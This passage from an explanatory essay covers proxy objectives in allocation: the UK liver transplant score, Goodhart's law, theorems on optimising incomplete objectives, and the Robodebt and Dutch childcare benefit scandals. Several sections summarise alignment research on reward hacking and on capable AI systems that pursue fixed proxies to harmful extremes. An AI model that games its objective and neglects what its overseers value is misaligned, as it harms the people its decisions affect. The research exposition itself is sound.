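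Unlike many machine-learned models, the score uses regression equations whose weights anyone with the right documents can read. Implausible weights in such a model are usually easy to spot. This fault was hard to see because statisticians had fitted one set of equations to patients with cancer and another to everyone else, so there was no single weight for having cancer.

Each equation for survival on the waiting list starts from the survival curve of a reference patient, *W*₀(*t*), and adjusts it:

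*W*(*t*) = *W*₀(*t*)^*h*

Here *h* is the patient's risk of death relative to the reference patient, and the weights determine *h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the non-cancer equation gives a patient with certain blood results a 60 per cent chance of surviving two years, while the cancer equation gives a patient with the same results and a very small tumour an 80 per cent chance. If a larger tumour multiplies the risk by 1.3, the chance falls to 0.8^1.3, or about 75 per cent. The weight on tumour size is sensible, since a bigger tumour makes death more likely, but the patient with the large tumour still has better predicted survival than the one with no tumour.

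The two groups of patients were different to begin with. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) gives the reference patients for the original models. The one without cancer was a man of 51 with alcohol-related liver disease and a bilirubin level of 62, while the one with cancer was 57 and had a level of 22. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, so the reference patient with cancer had a better-functioning liver. Each set of equations could fit its own patients reasonably well and still give absurd results when someone compared the same patient's scores from both sets.

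To find the fault, researchers had to put the same simulated patient through both sets of equations, once with cancer and once without. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) brought the problem to wider attention in The Lancet. NHS Blood and Transplant already had evidence of it from the pattern of offers. By 2020 its monitoring committee had raised concerns about the number of offers going to liver cancer patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020). A later simulation of the scheme, using people on the list in 2018–19, ranked a cancer patient first for only 5 per cent of donors, although 21 per cent of those on the list had cancer.

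The developers had chosen a five-year horizon because the data were available, but the simulations also showed that they had reliable data on survival without a transplant for only about two years. Most people on the list had received a transplant, died or left the list within that time, so there were very few deaths from which to estimate survival in years three to five. The predictions were sensitive to technical choices, such as which year's patients to use as the baseline.

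The statisticians tried fourteen versions of the score. Their working group recommended one that used published studies to build new baseline curves for survival without a transplant. It ranked a cancer patient first for 15 per cent of donors and produced 3,886 patient-years in the simulation, about 5 per cent fewer than the existing scheme's 4,086. The working group rejected the version with the most patient-years, 4,131, which ranked cancer patients first for only 3 per cent of donors. Choosing that version would have maximised the stated objective but made access for cancer patients worse. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, four and a half years after the scheme began.

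Correcting the cancer problem probably reduced younger patients' chances of a transplant, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. Of the patients aged 17 to 49 on the list in 2018–19, 41 per cent received one of the livers in the study, compared with 35 per cent in the simulation of the recommended version. For patients in their sixties, the figures were 55 and 63 per cent. Simulations do not reproduce real allocation exactly, and even in the simulation of the existing scheme, cancer patients received fewer livers than they did in reality. But the working group said when it recommended the change that it expected a shift in this direction.

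The five-year cap was a deliberate part of the design, and it was much harder to deal with than ordinary software errors. On 11 September 2019, for example, an untested change accidentally altered the number of patients who appeared in the rankings, and NHS Blood and Transplant removed the change eight days later.

### One patient's score

Patients had little chance of noticing these faults, because many did not know they had a score. Narayanan and colleagues describe the case of Sarah Meredith, whom the Financial Times interviewed for an investigation in November 2023. She was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. She learned by accident that the algorithm existed and would decide her place in the queue. Her liver doctors knew little about how it worked and could not override it, and there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service for an explanation,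 staff repeatedly told her she would not understand.

She eventually found a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team. Harrison also co-wrote the letter in The Lancet. By changing a patient's age in the calculator and leaving everything else the same, she could see how strongly the score depended on age without having to follow the equations. Changing the diagnosis reveals the cancer problem in much the same way.

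Meredith could use the calculator to show that her age affected her score, but nobody at her hospital had the power to move her up the list.

### The case for the score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), compared national records from before and after the scheme began. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer from the date they joined it. Giving more livers to sicker and older people could have worsened survival after a transplant, but it did not. Death rates on the list also became more equal across age groups. Someone who thinks an allocation system's first duty is to stop people dying in the queue could fairly call this a success, even though part of the improvement depended on younger patients waiting longer.

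The longer record is less clear. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since it began, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and the supply of livers also affects the figure, so the score may have saved lives even in years when the figure was no lower than before.

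It is also hard to know how much of the early improvement came from estimating benefit, because the scheme moved from regional to national offers at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change and a better measure of need account for the gains. In the original simulation, ranking by need alone saved as many lives as ranking by benefit, which partly supports their view. If they are right, the UK could have had most of the improvement without the part of the calculation meant to count life-years.

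Clinicians writing in The Lancet also defended how the score treats cancer patients. A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues summarises two of their replies. Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. They also noted that deaths on the waiting list had fallen. Qu and Schmelzle warned that MELD, a simpler severity score that the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

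These are good reasons not to rank every cancer patient highly, but they do not explain why a patient with a tumour should be predicted to live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without one. If cancer is likely to return after surgery, the model of survival after a transplant should reflect that. The working group at NHS Blood and Transplant had itself concluded that the original score gave cancer patients too little priority. Qu and Schmelzle's point is harder to answer, because the critics would need to show that a simpler score does better for the same patients.

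### The US argument over kidneys

The United States debated life-years much more publicly when it rewrote its rules for allocating kidneys. An early proposal, Life Years From Transplant, would have ranked candidates largely by how many extra years a kidney would give them. It had no five-year cap, so it favoured younger people, and many of the objections were about fairness to older ones. The compromise that took effect in December 2014 used expected survival mainly to match the best fifth of kidneys with the fifth of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant, and relied heavily on waiting time for the rest.

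Both the US proposal and the UK score were meant to count life-years, but they put opposite age groups at a disadvantage because they covered different periods. Counting a whole lifetime worked against older patients in the US proposal, and counting only five years worked against younger ones in the UK. People in the US could see which patients the proposal would favour and argued about whether that was right. Anyone who read only the UK's stated objective would have expected it to favour the young.

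Narayanan and colleagues recommend *Voices in the Code*, a book about the kidney rules, for its account of how public participation exposed flaws the developers had missed and made the result more legitimate. They also note that the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place. The UK did consult patients, and one group correctly identified the central problem. But no process obliged the developers to act on the warning, or at least to estimate the size of the effect before they went ahead.

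### The review and what has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024 or early 2025. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute. The seven organisations in the joint statement asked the reviewers to consider giving more weight to years of life beyond the cap, arguing that more data had become available since the scheme was designed.

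The draft recommendations of September 2025 went in a different direction. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood, describes the main ones:

- The score should be based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD.
- It should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating scores.
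- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and some diagnoses should earn standardised extra points.

A score based on need does not try to count life-years, so the five-year cap would no longer matter. The reviewers would remove the mismatch mainly by changing the objective, whereas the patient groups had suggested a better way to measure the original objective. Scoring by need should help younger patients, who were as ill as the older ones in the Edinburgh data. But it would not count the decades that a 35-year-old patient stands to gain. And if older patients do die sooner at the same level of illness, ignoring age could mean that more of them die waiting.

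Narayanan and colleagues had considered removing age and disliked the idea, although they thought it might be easier to defend to the public. They suggested two other remedies, collecting better data and constraining the calculation so that the ages of recipients roughly matched what society considers fair.

Putting this into practice has been slow. In its response, PSC Support complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made to the scheme. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 continued to rank patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. The score used fewer inputs than before, with 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, but it still included the patient's age.

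In November 2025, statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the letter in *The Lancet* that criticised the score, and Doug Thorburn, who led the review, had co-written the study defending it. There is no public sign that a replacement score, an official calculator or the proposed appeals process had come into use by late 2026.

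## What happens when an incomplete objective is pursued harder

The UK liver score left out years of life beyond the fifth, and the US care-management software left out illness that had cost little to treat. Both objectives were incomplete from the start. An organisation can do more harm by pursuing such an objective harder, for instance by choosing more selectively, searching through more options or setting targets for staff.

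Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people make it a target. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, quote the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 remark, made about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The law is a rule of thumb and does not specify when a measure will fail or how badly. Later researchers have built mathematical models to find out, and in some of them pursuing the measure harder does no harm.

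### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its examples involve wind speeds, school tests and a bounty on cobras, but each mechanism has a plausible counterpart in resource allocation.

Regressional failure occurs when selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose a housing agency interviews applicants and offers flats to those with the highest hardship scores. People reach the top of the list partly through real hardship and partly because they met a generous interviewer or had an unusually bad week. The agency should therefore expect their hardship to be less extreme than their scores. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

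Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases does not hold for unusual ones. Suppose a programme offers a visiting nurse to the patients with the most hospital visits. Among patients with up to ten visits a year, more visits may well mean more unmet need. But a patient with 150 visits is probably on dialysis and already sees a nurse three times a week.

Causal failure comes from the organisation's own actions. Suppose a city measures homelessness in each district by nights spent in shelters, and sends outreach workers where the figures are highest. One district makes its shelters harder to enter, hoping to reduce homelessness. People sleep outside instead, so recorded nights fall and the outreach workers go elsewhere.

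Adversarial failure, or gaming, comes from people with goals of their own. If clinics receive more places for patients with more recorded diagnoses, a clinic that wants places has a reason to record every minor complaint. The count can become less useful even if every record is true. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the economists Holmström and Milgrom, writing in 1991, with the basic result that people shift their effort towards the tasks someone measures.

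Luck and extreme cases can spoil a ranking even if nobody reacts to it, but the causal and adversarial mechanisms require someone to act. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimisation gets stronger, the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Allocation may not follow that order, because applicants and clinics have a lot at stake from the first day and can start gaming the criteria as soon as they learn them.

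### A model of what gets left out

The damage an incomplete objective does depends on what happens to the things it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the problem as a person handing a task to a machine.

The person values *L* attributes of the world, and a state of the world is a list of their levels, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L). Her utility *U*(*s*), a number for how good the state is overall, rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum level. The person gives the machine an objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The machine then moves the world gradually through possible states and eventually gets as close as it can to the best achievable score on that objective.

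According to Theorem 1, if the world settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. To see why, suppose the machine has stopped while one unmentioned attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly frees resources and does not lower the machine's score, because the objective does not include it. The machine could then raise its score by spending those resources on an attribute that the objective does include. The final state was therefore not the best achievable, which contradicts the assumption that the machine had reached the best achievable state.

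Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of its community. The same arithmetic can describe a benefits office that values speed, the number of claims it handles, accuracy, and help for people who struggle with forms. Each of the four has a score of at least zero, the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, and utility is the sum of the scores. The office starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), so it is slow and handles few claims but takes great care over them. Its managers then optimise speed and the number of claims, which are easy to measure.

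The table follows the office as it raises speed and volume equally and takes the resources equally from accuracy and help.

| Speed and volume (each) | Accuracy and help (each) | Score on the objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the managers are right to think that their objective works, because speed and volume are so low that extra resources do more good there than anywhere else. At (5, 5, 5, 5) utility reaches 20, the most that the constraint allows. After that the score keeps improving while the office gets worse, and by (7, 7, 1, 1) utility is back to 16. The last step is especially harmful, because it raises the score by only 0.14 and lowers utility by 1.86.

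An objective that covers more of the attributes does less damage. If the managers give equal weight to *J* of the four attributes and optimise them as far as possible, utility ends at 10√*J*, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. With three attributes, the office ends up better off than it started, even though the fourth has fallen to zero. This result assumes that utility is a simple sum, in which speed can make up for a lack of help, but it cannot do so for a claimant who is unable to complete the form without help.

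The loss in this example has a limit because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes. Take the set of states that are possible and have a utility of at least *u*:

{ *s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* }

The condition is that this set is compact for every *u*, meaning bounded and inclusive of its own boundary. Loosely, moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective that rises with each attribute it mentions will eventually bring utility down to any given level *u* or below, however low *u* is, provided the floor on any one omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, at least one incomplete objective is not guaranteed to cause such a loss.

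Compactness fails when attributes trade off at a constant rate. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and that sum can be at most 10, a machine could raise one attribute by a million and lower the other by a million without changing utility. Compactness holds, under some further technical conditions, when resources spent on an attribute have diminishing returns as that attribute rises.

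Diminishing returns of this kind are common in allocation, since a patient's tenth nurse visit in a week probably does less good than the first. Very low floors are rarer, because an office can stop helping people with forms but cannot give them less than no help. Theorem 1 is therefore more useful here than Theorem 2, because it identifies what an organisation is likely to neglect. It does not show that the neglect matters, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with the unmentioned attributes at their floors may not be a bad one.

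### Selecting people by score

Many allocation systems do not change the world gradually. They score a list of people and serve those at the top. A simpler equation describes them:

*M* = *G* + error

Here *M* is the score, *G* is the thing the organisation cares about, such as need, and the error is everything else that affects the score. Pursuing *M* harder means raising the cutoff. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define three ways this can go wrong:

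- In the benign case, the correlation between *M* and *G* among the people selected shrinks towards zero, but their average *G* keeps rising towards its maximum.
- In the weak case, their average *G* stays below some level short of the maximum, however high the cutoff.
- In the strong case, their average *G* falls towards its minimum.

If *G* and the error are independent and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the result is benign. Someone whose score is *d* points above average has an expected *G* that is *rd* points above average, where

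*r* = Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error))

and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls this fraction the reliability of the score. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives the same relationship for academic papers and their citation counts, with the fraction written as the squared correlation between the score and the true value.

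Suppose need averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the error has a standard deviation of 5. Then *r* is 100/125, or 0.8, and someone who scores 80 has an expected need of 74. If the error's standard deviation is also 10, *r* is 0.5 and someone with the same score has an expected need of 65.

This correction doesn't change anyone's place in the queue, since a higher score still means a higher expected need. It does matter if the amount of help depends on the score, or if a ministry uses the scores to forecast demand. The formula in *Decision System Engineering* shows that the highest score among 100 applicants is too high by an average of 5.6 points when *r* is 0.8, and by 17.7 points when *r* is 0.5.

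When *r* is 0.8, the correlation between score and need falls from 0.89 across the whole population to only about 0.53 among the top 1 per cent of scorers, because their scores are all similar. An auditor who saw only the people the programme had served might therefore conclude that the score was poor, although it had selected them well.

Correcting for error can sometimes improve the ranking too. In an example adapted from Demski and Garrabrant, need has a standard deviation of 1 point, and each applicant is equally likely to meet an assessor who adds 10 points or one who subtracts 10. If there are places for no more than half the applicants, ranking by raw score gives nearly every place to people who met the generous assessor. An analyst who knows how the error arises can tell from the scores which assessor each person met, and remove almost all of the error.

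Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. An error is heavy-tailed if huge values, though rare, are far more common than the normal curve implies. Misplaced decimal points or merged patient files could produce such errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus an independent error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As the cutoff rises, the average goal among those selected rises at first, then falls sharply back to the average for the whole population. A score of 50 requires an error of at least 49, and people with a goal of 0.1 are almost as likely to have such an error as people with a goal of 0.9. The highest scorers are then no better than a random draw, which makes this a weak case in Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms.

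El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted example had an error with a standard deviation only 1/256 of the goal's. Score and goal were almost perfectly correlated overall, and the score still failed at the top. They suggest a rough warning for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation is *ρ*, it may be counterproductive to select a fraction of people smaller than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, this is about half the population. A programme with room for 3 per cent would need a correlation of roughly 0.9996.

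Few real proxies come close to that, and some still work reasonably well. In the hospital data, for instance, the 3 per cent of patients with the highest predicted costs had three and a half times their share of the active chronic conditions. The warning does not apply if the errors are normally distributed or if the goal has a heavier tail than the error. In the second case, extreme scores come mostly from extreme need, so the score becomes more trustworthy at the top. An agency therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes produce its highest scores, and it cannot learn this from an overall correlation.

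The highest scorers can be the worst choices only if the score's error depends on the goal. Suppose a hardship fund ranks households by how low their reported income is. Employers report wages accurately, but a business owner may report a large loss for tax purposes while living comfortably. The lowest reported incomes could then belong to people in little hardship, and a stricter cutoff would make them a larger share of those selected.

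Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this can happen when errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be larger for people with a low *G*. In their example, the average *G* of the people selected falls towards zero as the cutoff rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter.

In a related theorem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the average goal of those selected falls without limit. An auditor who compared the average and spread of the errors for needy and less needy applicants would find no difference between the two groups, and would have to examine the largest errors separately.

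### How far this reaches in allocation

Many systems rank people once and serve a fixed share of them, a design that *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (2026) associates with admissions, hiring and promotion. Theorem 1 does not apply directly to such a ranking, because the ranking does not take resources away from anything. Selecting patients by cost does not change how ill they are. Whether the selected patients are ill depends on how illness and cost are related among the people on the list, and if sicker patients usually cost more, selecting for cost also selects for illness. The theorem's logic still applies in one respect, because a ranking places a person with a tiny advantage in the score above someone with a huge advantage in anything the score omits.

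It also matters whether the organisation fixes the number of places or the cutoff. According to *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026), adding independent noise to the scores can raise the average true value of the people selected if the cutoff stays the same, but not if the share of people selected stays the same.

Suppose anyone with a need of 30 or more qualifies for a benefit, and need again averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. With perfect measurement, 98 per cent of people qualify and their average need is 50.6. Measurement error with a standard deviation of 17 reduces the share who qualify to 84 per cent but raises their average need to 51.4. This is because the error mostly turns away people who should have qualified, and those people have below-average need. A ministry that judged the scheme by its recipients' average need would think the scheme had improved.

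The theorems apply more fully to the organisation that runs a ranking. Managers move staff towards whatever they measure, as in the benefits office, and clinics respond to the criteria. Developers also select when they choose one model out of many. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what the algorithm has already shown them. The test used to choose a version underestimated this shift. Test results correlated with the user's true satisfaction at 0.8, but the version with the best test result produced a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive but not compelling evidence about practice.

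An allocation system can change its own data in a similar way. If a care programme prevents crises, its patients will look healthier in next year's records, and a model trained on those records may learn that such patients do not need the programme. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) discusses this kind of feedback as performativity.

They also argue that nobody can know in advance at what point optimisation becomes harmful, so developers of general-purpose AI should accept a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about the general claim, noting that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always reduce performance. It recommends validating a proxy under the selection pressures and interventions that the proxy will guide.

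An agency that allocates care or housing can do this more easily than the developer of a general-purpose AI, because it makes many similar decisions and can check some of them. The sample assessments that a hospital could use to test its target would also show whether need keeps rising with the score, even among the highest scores. The sample would have to include many very high scores, because that is where heavy-tailed errors cause harm.

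### Limiting the pursuit and updating the objective

A proxy that fails only under strong optimisation may remain useful under weaker optimisation. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove such a result, which they call Goldilocks' law, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. It concerns AI far more capable than any risk score, with a fixed objective that contains limited information about what its designers want. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system of this kind does worse than one that acts with no information about its surroundings or its designers' wishes. A less capable system can do better than both.

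In their model of limited capability, the system chooses a mix of policies *P* that maximises

*λ* × (expected proxy reward) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀)

where *P*₀ is the mix it would follow without information, *D* measures how far *P* departs from it, and *λ* is the strength of optimisation. A small *λ* keeps the system close to *P*₀. The theorem covers any positive limit on the information in the objective, however small. As long as there is some chance that the default policies differ in quality, there is a proxy within the limit, and a positive *λ*, with which the system does better than *P*₀ on the true objective. This proves that a suitable combination exists, but does not explain how to find it. An agency could borrow the idea by letting a new score change only a small share of decisions at first and checking the results before going further.

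Demski and Garrabrant describe another form of restraint, quantilisation, in which the option is chosen at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of a trusted set. If scores in the trusted set are too high by at most *c* points on average, the chosen option's score is too high by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* at 1 point, drawing from the top tenth limits the expected overestimate to 10 points, and drawing from the top hundredth limits it to 100. For an agency, this would mean holding a lottery among a longer shortlist. The lottery protects against a few wildly wrong scores, but if the errors are normally distributed, it does less good than choosing the top scorers, who do have greater need on average.

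Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to change the objective as outcomes appear. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and decides which attributes the objective should mention. She picks those with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resources:

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ)

In the benefits office, this equals 1/(2*s*ᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for speed and volume and 0.07 for accuracy and help, so the managers are right to begin with speed and volume. Once the office reaches (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), it is 0.08 for speed and volume and 0.13 for accuracy and help, so they should switch to accuracy and help.

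Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves utility until the sensitivities even out, provided that the world does not change too much between reviews and the machine reduces unmentioned attributes only when this helps the mentioned ones. Without the second condition, a machine could destroy a lot of accuracy for a trivial gain in speed, and the only plan with a guaranteed result would be to switch it off immediately.

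Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider making the machine hold unmentioned attributes constant. In the benefits office, all the resources are already in use, so this prevents both losses and gains, and utility stays at 16. Combining the two ideas works better. In each round, the objective mentions only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine holds the others constant. The office could first move resources from accuracy to speed, reaching (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18, and then from help to volume, reaching (5, 5, 5, 5) and the maximum of 20. Under standard assumptions about diminishing returns, they prove that this method always converges to the best possible state.

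Marklund and colleagues also propose updating the objective, using feedback from designers, questions from the system, and what the system learns about people's wishes from its surroundings. They present this as a possible remedy but do not establish when it would prevent catastrophe.

The proofs about updating assume that the person can see every attribute at each review. A benefits office that records only speed and volume would not know when to change its objective. Some outcomes also take years to appear, and organisations can be slow to act on the ones they see, as NHS Blood and Transplant was in correcting the liver score for cancer patients. An agency that intends to update its objective therefore has to keep measuring what the objective leaves out, at least for a sample of people, and decide beforehand what result would prompt a change.

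## Objectives that count savings but not wrongful accusations

Measuring what an objective leaves out is especially important in systems that look for fraud. A welfare agency can easily count the money it recovers or refuses to pay, but it rarely has a figure for the harm to honest people it accuses or turns away. A system can therefore look successful while doing more harm than good.

An objective that counts savings but not wrongful accusations is one-sided. The agency's accounts show a loss when it pays someone who is not entitled to a benefit, but refusing someone who is entitled looks like a saving unless that person challenges the decision and wins.

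### A fraud test in numbers

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its test catches 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15 per cent. The test is fairly accurate, but there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among honest people produces more flags than a high success rate among fraudsters. In general, if *π* is the share of claims that are fraudulent, *s* the share of fraud the test catches and *f* the share of honest claims it flags, then

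share of flags that are right = *πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Now suppose the agency recovers 1,000 from each true case and spends 50 on each check. It takes in 900,000 and spends 292,500, so its accounts show a gain of 607,500. If each false flag does 200 worth of harm to an honest person, through late rent, lost working time or distress, the total harm is 990,000, and counting it turns the gain into a net loss of 382,500.

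The figure of 200 is invented, and nobody can put an exact value on the harm of weeks without money or an accusation of fraud. But an agency that leaves this harm out in effect values it at zero. In this example, the test does more harm than good if the harm of a false flag to an honest person is valued at more than about 123.

Leaving out the harm also changes where the agency should set its cutoff. Let *V* be the amount recovered from a true case, *c* the cost of a check and *h* the harm from a false flag. An agency that counts only money gains by checking anyone whose probability of fraud is above *c*/*V*, which here is 5 per cent. If it counts the harm as well, the cutoff rises to

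(*c* + *h*) / (*V* + *h*) = 250 / 1,200

or about 21 per cent. The agency that counts only money will therefore check people with a 6 per cent chance of fraud, 94 in 100 of whom are honest, and will be right to do so by its own measure.

The accounts become even more misleading if people have to prove their innocence. Suppose a fifth of the honest people flagged, 990 in all, cannot find the documents they need and pay 1,000 each. The agency then records another 990,000 in recoveries, which raises its recorded gain to 1,597,500, and it collects more money from honest people than from the fraud it catches.

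### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made mistakes of this kind on a national scale. The Department of Human Services designed it to find people who had under-reported their earnings while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The department took a person's employment income for the whole year from tax records.
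2. It spread that income evenly over the year's fortnights.
3. It compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, it invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to do so, it demanded repayment.

In an invented example, a student claims benefits for 13 fortnights, during which she earns nothing, and then works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. She reports all of this correctly. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having failed to report $1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. If her benefit should fall by 40 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates a debt of $5,200, although she owes nothing.

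The fault here is a target mismatch. The tax records and the arithmetic are correct, but average income over a year is a poor proxy for income in a particular fortnight. Averaging works for people with steady jobs, who are less likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explained in The Conversation that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

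Officials had seldom used averaging before, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, reported that the new measure was to cover more than 850,000 possible overpayments and recover over $1 billion. The measure also reversed the burden of proof. The department looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, so a person's ability to clear their name might depend on having kept payslips for five years.

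The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reported that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The wrongly collected money counted towards the savings the scheme was meant to produce until the government had to refund it.

There were many signs that something was wrong with Robodebt. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, members of an administrative tribunal rejected the use of averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes found it remarkable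 how little thought officials had given to the effect on recipients. She described ministers as on a "quest for savings".

Robodebt involved deception as well as a mistaken proxy. The Department of Social Services had advised that averaging would be unlawful, but the proposal that Cabinet's expenditure committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging or the legal problem. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It called both cases serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four people it investigated. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence.

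The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income, cancelled the existing ones and promised to repay what it had collected. It settled a class action in 2020 for a reported $1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts, and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has carried out those on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

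### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It used an algorithm to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with high scores. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty.

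The amounts were ruinous because recovery was all or nothing. A parent who had not paid all of their own contribution, or could not document it, could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family receives €9,000, owes a contribution of €1,000 and pays only €800 of it. Under a proportionate rule, the family might repay about €200, but under the all-or-nothing rule it repays €9,000.

This rule also makes it profitable to accuse more people. If a check costs €50, an office that counts only money needs at least a 25 per cent chance of finding an error to justify checking for a €200 recovery. For a €9,000 recovery, a chance of 0.6 per cent is enough. A savings target can therefore justify investigating more innocent families when the penalty for a small mistake is harsher.

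*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Later that year the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including as an indicator in the risk-scoring system.

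The government offered each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000. Parents with larger losses had to apply for more, and many were still waiting for a decision in 2025.

A less biased algorithm would have spread the accusations more evenly, but families with small errors would still have faced enormous debts. A proportionate recovery rule would have made the algorithm's mistakes much less damaging, although migrants would still have faced more than their share of the checks.

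### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

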